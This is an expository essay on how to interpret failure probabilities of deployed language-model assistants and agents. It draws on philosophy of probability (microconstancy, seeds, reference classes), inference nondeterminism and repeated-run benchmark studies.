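### Whether the method makes a probability objective

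Several of these writers suggest that the physical process turns a distribution of starting conditions into something objective. In *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, de Canson (2022) argues that it does not do so in any of the senses of "objective" they have in mind.

A probability may be objective in the sense that it describes the world rather than a state of mind. De Canson points out that the method is a mathematical theorem, and that the only probabilities in it are those of the starting speeds. The theorem therefore yields a frequency of black only if these are frequencies, and yields a credence if they are credences. Strevens could accept this, because he doesn't expect the theorem to supply the frequencies of starting speeds that his definition uses.

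A credence may also be objective in the sense that anyone who disagrees with it is wrong. Here de Canson compares the wheel with an urn of six numbered balls whose odd-numbered balls are white. A person who gives balls 1, 3 and 5 a credence of 0.1 each should give white a credence of 0.3. If she gives white 0.5 instead, because she doesn't know which balls are white, her credences conflict, since "white" and "1, 3 or 5" describe the same draws. Someone whose credences about spin speeds don't match her credence in black makes the same mistake, which violates a general requirement of consistency rather than a rule specific to wheels.

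Myrvold's defenders put more weight on robustness, meaning that the probability of black barely changes when the distribution of speeds changes. Robertson and Franklin treat agreement between people who start with different opinions as a kind of objectivity. De Canson replies that many properties of a chaotic system depend sensitively on its starting conditions and are no less objective for that, though they are harder to discover.

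De Canson's argument about the theorem seems right, but the method is still useful in practice. An engineer who wants a failure rate normally has to know the distribution of starting conditions in detail. If the system is microconstant, she only needs to know that the distribution is fairly smooth. De Canson similarly argues that when a process meets the two conditions, scientists who repeat an experiment many times don't need to reproduce its exact starting conditions.

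### One slot machine with two chances

A single event can depend on starting conditions at more than one stage, and Gallow invents a slot machine to show what follows. Each pull of the lever produces a number between 0 and 1. The machine pays out if the number lies between 0.222 and 0.223. The first number comes from a seed S₀, and each later number comes from the one before it by the rule

Sₙ₊₁ = (aSₙ + b) modulo 1

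where a and b are fixed and "modulo 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The seed therefore settles whether the 300th pull pays out. Gallow suggests trying a = 9245.8698 and b = 6.282. Of 100,000 evenly spaced seeds, about 100 then lead to a payout on the 300th pull, and they lie scattered over the whole range. Almost any smooth distribution of seeds gives that payout a probability of about 1/1000.

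The casino's owners, however, chose the seed by picking six candidates at random and rolling a die to decide between them. Only the third candidate leads to a payout on the 300th pull, so the machine will pay out on that pull if and only if the die landed on three. Almost any smooth distribution over the ways to throw a die gives this a probability of about 1/6.

Gallow holds that the payout has both chances, because each follows from a true account of how the payout depends on earlier conditions. But someone who knows all of this should have a credence of 1/6. Given 6,000 machines with this history, she should expect about 1,000 payouts on the 300th pull, not six.

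A gambler who knows that exactly one of the six candidates pays out should use the chance of 1/6, not 1/1000. That knowledge is evidence about which seed the machine received, so it is inadmissible relative to the chance of 1/1000 and overrides it. The chance of 1/6 already takes that knowledge into account, and nothing else in the story overrides it. Gallow shows that 1/6 can't take priority just because the die roll came before the seed entered the machine. The random choice of the six candidates came earlier still, and a calculation that includes it gives 1/1000 again. A gambler who has never heard of the six candidates should still say 1/1000.

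The two figures are consistent. If many casinos chose six candidates at random, about six casinos in every 1,000 would have exactly one candidate that pays out on the 300th pull. A sixth of those casinos' machines would receive that candidate, or about one machine in 1,000 overall.

### Fixed seeds and fresh seeds

The billing assistant resembles the slot machine if its only randomness comes from a seed. The company can draw a new seed for every request, or draw one seed at the start and keep it. Suppose again that customers send only the three requests in the original example, always in the same words, and that they send a million a month. The table leaves out "What do I owe?" because the assistant never fails on it.

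| Request | Requests a month | Failures with a new seed each time | Failures with one seed, drawn once |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did my bill go up?" | 50,000 | About 50 | None (probability 0.999) or 50,000 (probability 0.001) |
| "Split this bill between two tenants" | 100 | About 50 | None (probability 0.5) or 100 (probability 0.5) |

Whether the company uses fresh seeds or keeps a single one, the average is 50 failures for each type of request, and the probability beforehand that a given request will fail is the same. But with a single seed, requests of the same type either all fail or all succeed. A manager who takes "one failure in 10,000" to mean about 100 failures a month would be roughly right if the seeds are fresh. If the company keeps one seed, there is one chance in a thousand that the manager will face 50,000 complaints.

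Suppose the company picks six candidate seeds, its engineers try each of them on "Why did my bill go up?", and exactly one fails. If a colleague who hasn't seen the results then rolls a die to choose the seed, the chance that the assistant will fail on this request rises from 1/1000 to 1/6, and the expected number of failures on it rises from 50 a month to about 8,300. The engineers should discard the bad candidate instead. By choosing the seed deliberately, they would control the starting conditions as the coin-tossing machine does, and the share of all seeds that fail could no longer be used to estimate how often the assistant fails.

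A failure rate averaged over all seeds describes a policy of drawing a new seed each time. So if the company uses a fixed seed, it has to report how it chose that seed and what it has tested with it.

### Whether seeds meet the conditions

Strevens, Gallow and the others wrote about wheels, coins, gases and slot machines. None of them applied their conditions to learned systems in the works above, so doing so is a further inference.

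Seeds look like good candidates because a common kind of generator accepts about 4.3 billion of them, and a well-designed one turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated sequences. The seeds that make the assistant fail should then be scattered without pattern, much as the winning seeds are in Gallow's slot machine. The rarer the failures, the larger a block of neighbouring seeds must be before its share of failures is steady. The table shows the block size at which that share will usually be within 10 per cent of the share across all seeds.

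| Share of seeds that fail | Neighbouring seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 million |

A program might use the time in milliseconds as its seed. A block of 400 seeds would last less than half a second, and customers' requests will be spread evenly enough over that time. A block of 400,000 would last about seven minutes, which is still short compared with the daily rise and fall in traffic. But a block of 400 million would last more than four days, and traffic varies over that time, so macroperiodicity fails. The failure rate may still come out right, because nothing connects the bad seeds with the busy hours. If only one seed in a billion led to failure, there would be about four bad seeds altogether, and no block size would give a steady share of bad seeds.

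A programming mistake can also remove the smoothness. Suppose a program keeps reusing the same 16 seeds, and half of all possible seeds fail on a request to split a bill. Between 4 and 12 of the 16 will probably fail, so the long-run failure rate on that request could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent, and it would stay the same until someone found the mistake.

Independence needs a separate check. A program that assigns seeds in order, 1 for the first request and 2 for the next, does not meet Strevens's condition on pairs, because each seed determines the next. The outcomes may still behave as if they were independent, but only because the generator scrambles neighbouring seeds thoroughly. Engineers can test this by checking whether failures follow one another more often than they would if the outcomes were independent.

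### How failures lie among requests

Requests are a harder case than seeds. Spin speeds have a natural order, so it is clear which are neighbours. Two requests could count as neighbours because they share a topic, a language, a length or most of their words. A system may be microconstant under one of these groupings but not another. The objection about peculiar scales, which seemed artificial for the wheel, is therefore a practical problem for requests.

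The billing assistant is not microconstant when we group requests by topic, because it never fails on requests about what a customer owes but fails on half of the requests to split a bill.

Two hypothetical assistants each fail on one request in 10,000. The first fails at that rate in every language. The second fails on 1 per cent of Portuguese requests, which make up 1 per cent of the total, and never fails in any other language. Both are equally likely to pass 10,000 tests without a failure, so that result would not distinguish them. If Portuguese then rises to 10 per cent of requests, the first assistant will still have about 100 failures in a million requests, but the second will have about 1,000.

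In some systems, a trivial change of wording may turn a success into a failure, or the reverse, with no discernible pattern. Wording then plays the same role as spin speed, and the failure rate on a topic will hardly depend on how customers write. This sensitivity makes the total number of failures easier to predict, but users rightly dislike it because they can't tell which requests are safe. If the system instead fails on every request that contains the word "flatmate", users can learn to avoid the word, but the failure rate will depend on how many of them have flatmates.

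Engineers can test whether a system's failures are scattered evenly or clustered. Suppose one request in 10,000 fails and they have collected 50 failures, which takes about 500,000 requests. They write 20 rewordings of each failed request and run all 1,000. If failures are scattered evenly, the rewordings should fail no more often than other requests, so probably none will fail. If 400 fail, the failures are clustered, and the engineers should report a separate rate for each cluster they find.

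Even when a system's failures are evenly scattered, the strike ratio is a guide to how often it will fail only if customers' requests are spread smoothly. A help page that suggests a particular wording can lead thousands of people to send the same sentence, and an attacker who has found a phrasing that fails will send only that one. In both cases the requests are concentrated on a single input, as with the machine that always spins the wheel at the same speed.

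Where the two conditions fail, the rival accounts of the starting distribution no longer give the same probability. One example is the assistant with a fixed seed whose customers prefer the phrasings on which it fails. Counting phrasings gives a failure probability of 0.5, while counting requests gives 0.9. Strevens's definition gives no probability if the phrasings that fail form a solid block, although he allows that failure could inherit one from a physical probability for what customers type, if there is one. Gallow suggests that in such cases the chance may have no exact value and only lie within a wide interval. The manager who has to pay for the failures needs the 0.9, which he can get only from a record of what customers write.

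## Whether a deployed model is deterministic, and whether it matters

Engineers were arguing about whether software could have a failure probability long before anyone deployed a language model, and their safety standards still differ on this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

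### Systematic failures and random inputs

In March 2015 the dispute resumed on a mailing list for safety engineers. Nick Tudor, a consultant, argued that a program either works in its context of use or doesn't. He wrote that a messy world may make its failures look random, but its execution is not random. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Bev Littlewood (2015) accepted, as he had in his writing for thirty years, that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. But nobody knows which inputs will arrive or when one will make the program fail, and he thought this uncertainty was enough to make failure a random process.

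Tudor called the environment random. Littlewood replied that a program which meets its faults at random also fails at random. So far they disagree only about what to call random. Both could accept that p, for a fully deterministic assistant, is the share of requests on which it fails.

In the same thread, Yiannis Papadopoulos (2015) compared software to dice, which people describe with probabilities even though the laws of physics determine how they land.

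Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, distinguish determinism from predictability. They call a program nominally deterministic if its starting memory and its inputs so far fix the contents of its memory at every later stage. A pseudo-random generator meets this definition, although it is designed so that nobody can in practice predict its output without running it. Another example is a program that repeats a simple arithmetical step a huge number of times, then returns 1 or 0 depending on whether the result is below 0.5. If the step is chaotic, rounding errors grow until the computed answer may bear no relation to the mathematically correct one.

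Ladkin and colleagues give two reasons for applying probability to deterministic programs. First, people can bet on a fact that is already settled but unknown to them, such as the number of orange sweets in a jar. Second, inputs may arrive with certain frequencies, so one can ask what proportion of them lead to failure. Either reason justifies using statistics, but the first yields a credence and the second a frequency. Ladkin and colleagues therefore answer Tudor without settling whether p is an objective chance.

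### Programs that remember

Daniels and Tudor object that many reliability models assume a program has the same probability of success on every run, which is often false. This is a better objection than determinism. For example, a program might add one to a counter on each run and give a wrong output when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It would succeed 65,535 times in a row and then fail. Another program might mishandle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then break down on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each also doesn't show that one copy will run for two hours.

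A defender of failure probabilities can treat the counter's value and the date as part of the input x. If the counter is equally likely to be at any of its 65,536 values when a request arrives, p is 1 in 65,536. The 65,535 clean tests were misleading because they covered every value except the one that fails. The same number of tests at randomly chosen counter values would have found the fault with a probability of about 63 per cent. Testers therefore have to sample a program's stored states as well as its requests, which is much harder because they may not know which states matter.

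Daniels and Tudor concede that a constant success probability may be a fair assumption for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. A chat assistant that begins every conversation with the same weights and instructions is closer to this case than an agent that edits files and keeps notes for later is.

E. Douglas Jensen (2015), who worked on military systems, doubted that standard random models describe software failures in combat. He wrote that such failures are irregular and depend on one another, and that an opponent helps to cause them. He also disputed Littlewood's claim that probability is the only way to calculate with uncertainty. Littlewood had already said that the simple models do not suit every system. An opponent who hunts for weaknesses makes it unsafe to assume independent requests and a fixed q(x), and a public assistant has such opponents too. This limits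 how far anyone can rely on a single p, but it does not make determinism an obstacle to probability.

### What varies when a language model replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a pseudo-random generator. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same reply.

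In practice, a deployed model often gives different replies to the same request, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

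The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 on a computer, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

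He rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The change slowed the system down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism.

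Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server is deterministic in one sense, because the same complete set of requests always gives the same replies. But a user can't see other people's requests, so the reply to the same request seems to vary. If a company required the reply to name Queens at the 103rd token, the failure rate on this request would be 0.8 per cent, even with no random sampling. Someone with a record of every batch could describe each failure as determined, while the 0.8 per cent figure comes from a coarser description that leaves out other users' requests.

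*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to tokens across several chips and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. A model will therefore nearly always repeat a token that is much more probable than the others, but its output may change when the top tokens have similar probabilities.

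Small differences have more time to grow in agents, which take many steps and use tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two sets of supporting software. A model's score on a single pass through the benchmark varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pass. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same data imply that a developer needs about 9 passes to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

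The world around an agent changes too. Ladkin and colleagues list several things that break nominal determinism, including intermittent hardware faults, stored data, clocks, and race conditions, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. An agent that searches the web or reads a live database runs into most of these.

A model's attempts at the same task can vary widely even when the software environment starts in the same state. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) restored its business software to an identical state before every run, and one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679. On an expense-claim task, Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. *SaaS-Bench* suggests that Doubao's failure may be deterministic.

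### Two agents that both fail one time in ten

An average failure rate doesn't show that Qwen performs erratically and Doubao steadily. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, eight times each. The first always fails on ten tasks and always succeeds on the other 90. The second has a one in ten chance of failing each time it attempts any task. Both have an average failure probability of 0.1.

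| | Ten tasks always fail | Every task fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed eight times out of eight | 90 | About 43 |
| Tasks failed eight times out of eight | 10 | Almost certainly none |
| Probability that a second attempt succeeds after a failure | 0 | 0.9 |
| Failure probability with up to three attempts | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The last row applies only if someone notices each failure and tries again. Retries make the second agent a hundred times more reliable but don't help the first. However, a company can find the ten tasks the first agent always fails and give them to human staff, which it can't do for the second agent because that agent's failures aren't confined to particular tasks.

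Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of variation mathematically. Let τ² be the variance of the per-task failure rate r across all the tasks that an agent might meet. If testers draw M of these tasks at random and run each N times, their estimate of p has the variance

(τ² + the average of r(1 − r) / N) / M

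For the first agent, τ² is 0.09 and the average of r(1 − r) is 0, since r is always 0 or 1. For the second, τ² is 0 and the average of r(1 − r) is 0.09. With 100 tasks and one run of each, both estimates have a standard error of 3 percentage points. Running each task eight times reduces the second agent's standard error to about 1.1 points, but the first agent's stays at 3 points unless the testers add new tasks.

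Milletarì and Kundu treat averaging over tasks as a form of coarse-graining. They also warn that repetition cannot correct for choosing tasks that differ from those the agent is given in use.

### What repeated runs have found

Several studies ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that some outcomes changed between runs. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each. In 268 of the 876 pairs of model and task (30.6 per cent), the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer's interface. GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, attempted 278 tasks twice and passed 52.5 per cent both times, but 17.3 per cent of the tasks changed outcome between the two runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of Sonnet on 87 tasks.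 Sonnet passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time.

The table compares these results with two extreme cases, one where every task has the same pass rate and one where no task's outcome ever changes.

| Model and result | If all tasks had the same rate | Found | If no task changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.7-max, emergencies passed three times out of three | 20.4% | 50.7% | 58.9% |
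| gemini-3.5-flash, the same | 21.0% | 42.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, interface tasks with different outcomes in two runs | 49.9% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Sonnet, tasks passed five times out of five | 0.03% | 13.8% | 19.3% |

Every result lies between the extremes, and all except Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is slightly over halfway, are clearly nearer to the case in which outcomes never change. Differences between tasks therefore account for much of these failure rates, but chance variation between runs is too large to ignore. The two models in the cockpit have almost the same average, but an airline that wanted consistent behaviour would prefer Qwen.

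Instability also depends on the agent. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, found that Gemini's outcome changed within three attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, while Astra's changed on 8. A low count does not by itself show that an agent is good, because an agent that always failed would have a count of zero.

A small number of runs can make a difficult task look impossible. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 73 per cent probability of failing three runs in a row. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent succeeds in all, some or none of three runs, and attributes failure in all three to a lack of capability. In support, it reports that agents varied less in the sequence of tools they used on those tasks than on tasks with mixed results.

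*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the same kind of warning about its own figures. A small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs, but an agent that solves a task one time in ten would still have a 43 per cent probability of failing it eight times in a row. Two modified versions of the agent made 664 further attempts at these 83 tasks and succeeded in only 10, where a success rate of one in ten would have produced about 66 successes. Unless the modifications made the agent much worse, its success rate on most of the 83 tasks must be well below one in ten, although nobody has shown that it is exactly zero.

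Measurements of instability also vary between campaigns. In two campaigns with the same configuration, Sonnet's scores varied on 25.3 per cent of 87 tasks in the first and 46.0 per cent of 50 tasks from the same set in the second. A random selection of 50 should have included about 13 such tasks, but the second campaign had 23. Either the selection was unusual or something outside the recorded configuration had changed.

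### Failure as a rate per minute

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a simple law for how agents fail on long tasks. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had recorded how long people took on each of 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and had estimated each agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

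Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate. For every minute of work that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake, provided it has made none so far. If h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon and t the length of the task, then

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. Ord compared the horizon to the half-life of a radioactive atom. Success may fall this way because a long task consists of many small steps, and failure at any of them ruins the whole task.

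The law also predicts how much shorter the horizon is at higher reliability. The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon should be about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR had measured an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

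Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which

probability of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

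The choice of curve matters most when high reliability is needed. For an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent, the 99 per cent horizon is 52 seconds if the hazard is constant and about 3 seconds if κ is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99 per cent horizon some 20 times as long. These curves therefore cannot give a dependable estimate of the task length at which an agent fails only once in a hundred tasks. Even the 50 per cent figures depend somewhat on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered them by up to 20 per cent for recent models.

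A falling curve may not mean that an agent becomes safer as it works. Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with horizon curves, because they cannot separate changes during a task from differences between tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easier, with a half-life of four hours, and half are harder, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

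| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average | Prediction from the one-hour average with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |

The average pass rate falls more slowly than a constant hazard would predict, even though the hazard is constant within each task. Repeated runs would reveal the mixture, because the two-hour tasks would split into two groups, one with a pass rate near 71 per cent and the other near 6 per cent.

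Real tasks seem to differ this much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a task can be as hard for a model as an average task 23 times as long. On this analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80 per cent horizon of about 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but less than a minute for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that some of the human completion times are rough estimates, and that errors in them probably exaggerate the spread in difficulty.

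The idea that longer tasks offer more chances to fail has held up better than the assumption of a constant failure rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that, across 10,664 attempts, success rates fall as the number of steps rises on tasks that are not trivial for the model. For example, if steps are independent, a success rate of 98 per cent per step gives 85 per cent over 8 steps and 52 per cent over 32.

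The comparison with radioactive atoms can also mislead. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, as Ord's law predicts. Each one-hour task may have a pass rate of one half, and each two-hour task a pass rate of one quarter. But the agent may instead be deterministic, and half of the one-hour tasks and three quarters of the two-hour tasks may contain a step it always fails. Success rate falls with task length in the same way in both cases, so only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish them.

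### Seeds, tasks and indeterminism

We can use GPT-5 mini's two runs to roughly divide the uncertainty about whether it will fail into two parts. If a task has pass rate r, two independent runs differ with probability 2r(1 − r), so half of the 17.3 per cent of tasks that changed outcome, 0.087, estimates the variance within tasks. The total variance of one outcome is 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249, so about 35 per cent of it comes from whatever changed between the runs, such as sampling and batch sizes. The other 65 per cent comes from not knowing which task the agent will face. Knowing the task and its pass rate would remove this larger part, and also knowing the seed, the batches and the state of every tool would remove the rest.

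A company could turn variation between runs into variation between tasks without changing the weights, by giving each task a fixed seed and holding everything else constant. The seed would then determine each outcome in advance, as with the slot machine. The agent that fails one time in ten on every task would instead fail every time on about ten of the 100 tasks and never on the rest.

Neither part needs fundamental indeterminism. A pseudo-random generator or the unseen requests of other users can produce the variation within tasks, and the variation between tasks needs only a mixture of easy and hard ones. If the company drove its sampling with radioactive decay instead, an incompatibilist could call the one-in-ten probability of failure a genuine chance, at least until the atoms had decayed. The agent would still fail on about one task in ten, and its managers would have no reason to change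 their budget. But an attacker who learned the seed of a pseudo-random generator and could run a copy of the agent under the same conditions could work out in advance which attempts would fail. He could not do this if the random numbers came from radioactive decay.

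## Which cases the probability refers to

Unlike the requests in the examples so far, real requests belong to many types at once, and each type can have its own failure rate. Suppose the company with the billing assistant sells electricity, and a customer asks whether she qualifies for a discount because she runs a dialysis machine at home. Her message is medical, in Welsh, and very long. The company has records of 12 million requests from the past year, and the table gives invented figures for the types her message belongs to.

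| Class | Requests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 12,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.0001 |
| Medical | 60,000 | 120 | 0.002 |
| Very long | 120,000 | 600 | 0.005 |
| Welsh | 24,000 | 240 | 0.01 |
| Medical and very long | 600 | 6 | 0.01 |
| Medical and Welsh | 120 | 3 | 0.025 |
| Welsh and very long | 240 | 12 | 0.05 |
| Medical, Welsh and very long | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every rate in the table is correctly calculated, and each could reasonably be taken as the probability that the assistant will fail on her message. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

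### The narrowest class with reliable data

Hans Reichenbach, a frequentist who wrote about the problem in 1949, advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. The class of all requests is too broad, because it ignores everything the company knows about the message. The class with all three features contains only two messages, too few for reliable statistics. That leaves three classes with two features each, whose rates are 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. None of these classes lies inside another, so none is the narrowest.

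Chance variation in the counts doesn't explain all of this disagreement. At 95 per cent confidence, the long-run failure rate is between about 0.4 and 2 per cent for long medical messages, and between about 3 and 9 per cent for long Welsh ones. The customer's message belongs to both classes. If the company waited until it had thousands of long medical messages in Welsh, it could use that class instead, but her message also mentions a landlord, which might put it in a still narrower class with a different failure rate.

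Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) mentions another method, fitting a statistical model to the whole record and reading off a figure for the individual. The engineers then have to decide how the features combine. The estimate for this message is about 1.7 per cent if each feature adds its own extra risk, and about 91 per cent if each multiplies the odds of failure. For all three pairs in the table, adding gives too low a rate and multiplying too high, so the true rule is probably somewhere in between, but the record doesn't determine it.

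*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that the reference class problem is a problem. People make predictions to act on them, so they should choose a method whose predictions match the number of failures in the groups of cases that matter to their decisions. Suppose that passing a message to a Welsh-speaking member of staff costs £4 and a failure costs £200. Passing it on is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 0.02. Predicting 0.0001 for every request gives the right total of 1,200 failures a year, but no messages would go to staff. With a separate rate for long Welsh messages, 240 of them would have gone to staff, which would have cost £960 and saved £2,400.

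This is good advice for a policy that covers many requests. It is less helpful for the dialysis customer, because the rate for long Welsh messages is a reason to pass hers on and the rate for long medical messages is a reason not to.

### Why other interpretations face the problem too

Critics usually raise the reference class problem against frequentism. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main interpretations of probability also have it.

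The classical interpretation divides the number of favourable possibilities by the total number, so the probability depends on how one lists them. In Dawid's example of tossing two coins, the probability of two heads is 1/3 if the possibilities are no heads, one head and two heads, but 1/4 if one lists the results of each coin in order. A long-run propensity theorist also has to specify which arrangement people would be repeating. People might resend the same message with new seeds or send other messages in Welsh, and the system can fail at different rates in the two cases.

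If coherence is the only constraint on a person's credences, she can give the message any probability she likes, and so seems to avoid the reference class problem. Hájek calls accounts that avoid it this way "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why anyone should be guided by probabilities. If she adds a rule that her credence should match the known frequency, she has to decide which frequency to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that replacing propensities with credences doesn't solve the problem, because people still need to know which objective considerations should constrain their credences.

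Hájek separates a metaphysical problem, about what the probability of an event is, from an epistemological one, about which probability someone should use. He thinks the metaphysical problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional. On this view, the probability of failure is 0.01 given that a message is in Welsh and 0.002 given that it is medical, and there is no unconditional probability for these to contradict. He concedes that the epistemological problem remains, and the company faces this problem.

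Even stating the condition may not determine a single probability. Hájek suggested that frequentists could give the probability that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. *A Unifying Perspective* replies that two mortality tables can give different figures for such men. Similarly, the company's figure for Welsh messages depends on which year's records it uses.

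### The risk of one message

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. Dawid traces the number to a genetics company's website, which listed a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. He asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat a figure for a group as her own risk. *A Unifying Perspective* says they were, provided they understood that the risk depended on a model and was not something they had discovered about her.

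Dawid is more doubtful. A frequentist can apply a group's rate to one member if all the members are alike in every relevant way. Someone who works with credences needs only to regard the members as exchangeable, so they may differ in ways she doesn't know about. This weaker condition also fails once she learns something distinctive about the member in question, as the company has about this message.

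Even when exchangeability holds, it can support several different risks for one event. Dawid imagines Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, the rate at which other students fail statistics, or the rate at which he would fail this exam if he kept retaking it. Anyone who learned just one of these rates could reasonably adopt it as their credence, but the rates will usually differ. The assistant has three similar rates for the dialysis message: its failure rate on other requests, other assistants' failure rate on this message, and its own failure rate on this message over many seeds.

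The rate over repeated attempts looks like the best candidate for a true individual risk, since in Dawid's example no data about other students or exams would change it. That view is harder to defend if each result affects Karl's confidence. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for success and one green ball for failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The probability of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, and 2/3 on the second if the first succeeded. Over endless attempts, the share of successes settles at a limit that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 and depends heavily on the early draws, so it would be odd to call that limit Karl's risk on his first attempt. The same problem would arise for an agent that saves its past answers and copies from them.

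Dawid finds little evidence for "deep" risk, a limit that a probability would settle at as more detail is added. The group of people who match an individual shrinks with every added detail, until only the individual is left. Enough detail about a coin toss might bring the probability of heads to 0 or 1. Dawid has some sympathy for the idea that a coin's probability settles at a less detailed level, but doesn't think this would justify assuming deep risk in ordinary cases.

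Dawid also rejects putting a margin of error on an individual's risk. In a debate about predicting violent crime, Hart and colleagues considered a player who wins a card game unless he is dealt a diamond. They gave his chance of winning a single deal as 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 99 per cent. Dawid objects that the player's success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100 per cent, which such an interval does not usefully describe. The engineer can give an interval for the failure rate of a class of messages, but giving one for whether this message fails would be the same mistake.

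### Whether data could reveal an individual probability

Suppose a forecaster gives each request its own probability of failure, using fixed information such as its language, topic and length. Someone can check her forecasts on any group of requests selected using that information by comparing her average forecast with the share that failed. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such check over an endless series of requests, the difference between their forecasts shrinks to zero. Group frequencies can therefore almost determine the probabilities of individual cases.

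The result does not determine the probability for the dialysis message, because a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass. No method is sure to produce forecasts that pass whatever happens. The probabilities also depend on the forecaster's information. A second forecaster who also sees the seeds would give different probabilities, perhaps only 0s and 1s. Among the requests to which the first forecaster gives 0.01, the second forecaster's probabilities would average 0.01 in the long run. Dawid concludes that probabilities between 0 and 1 make sense even in a deterministic world, but that objective individual risks do not exist.

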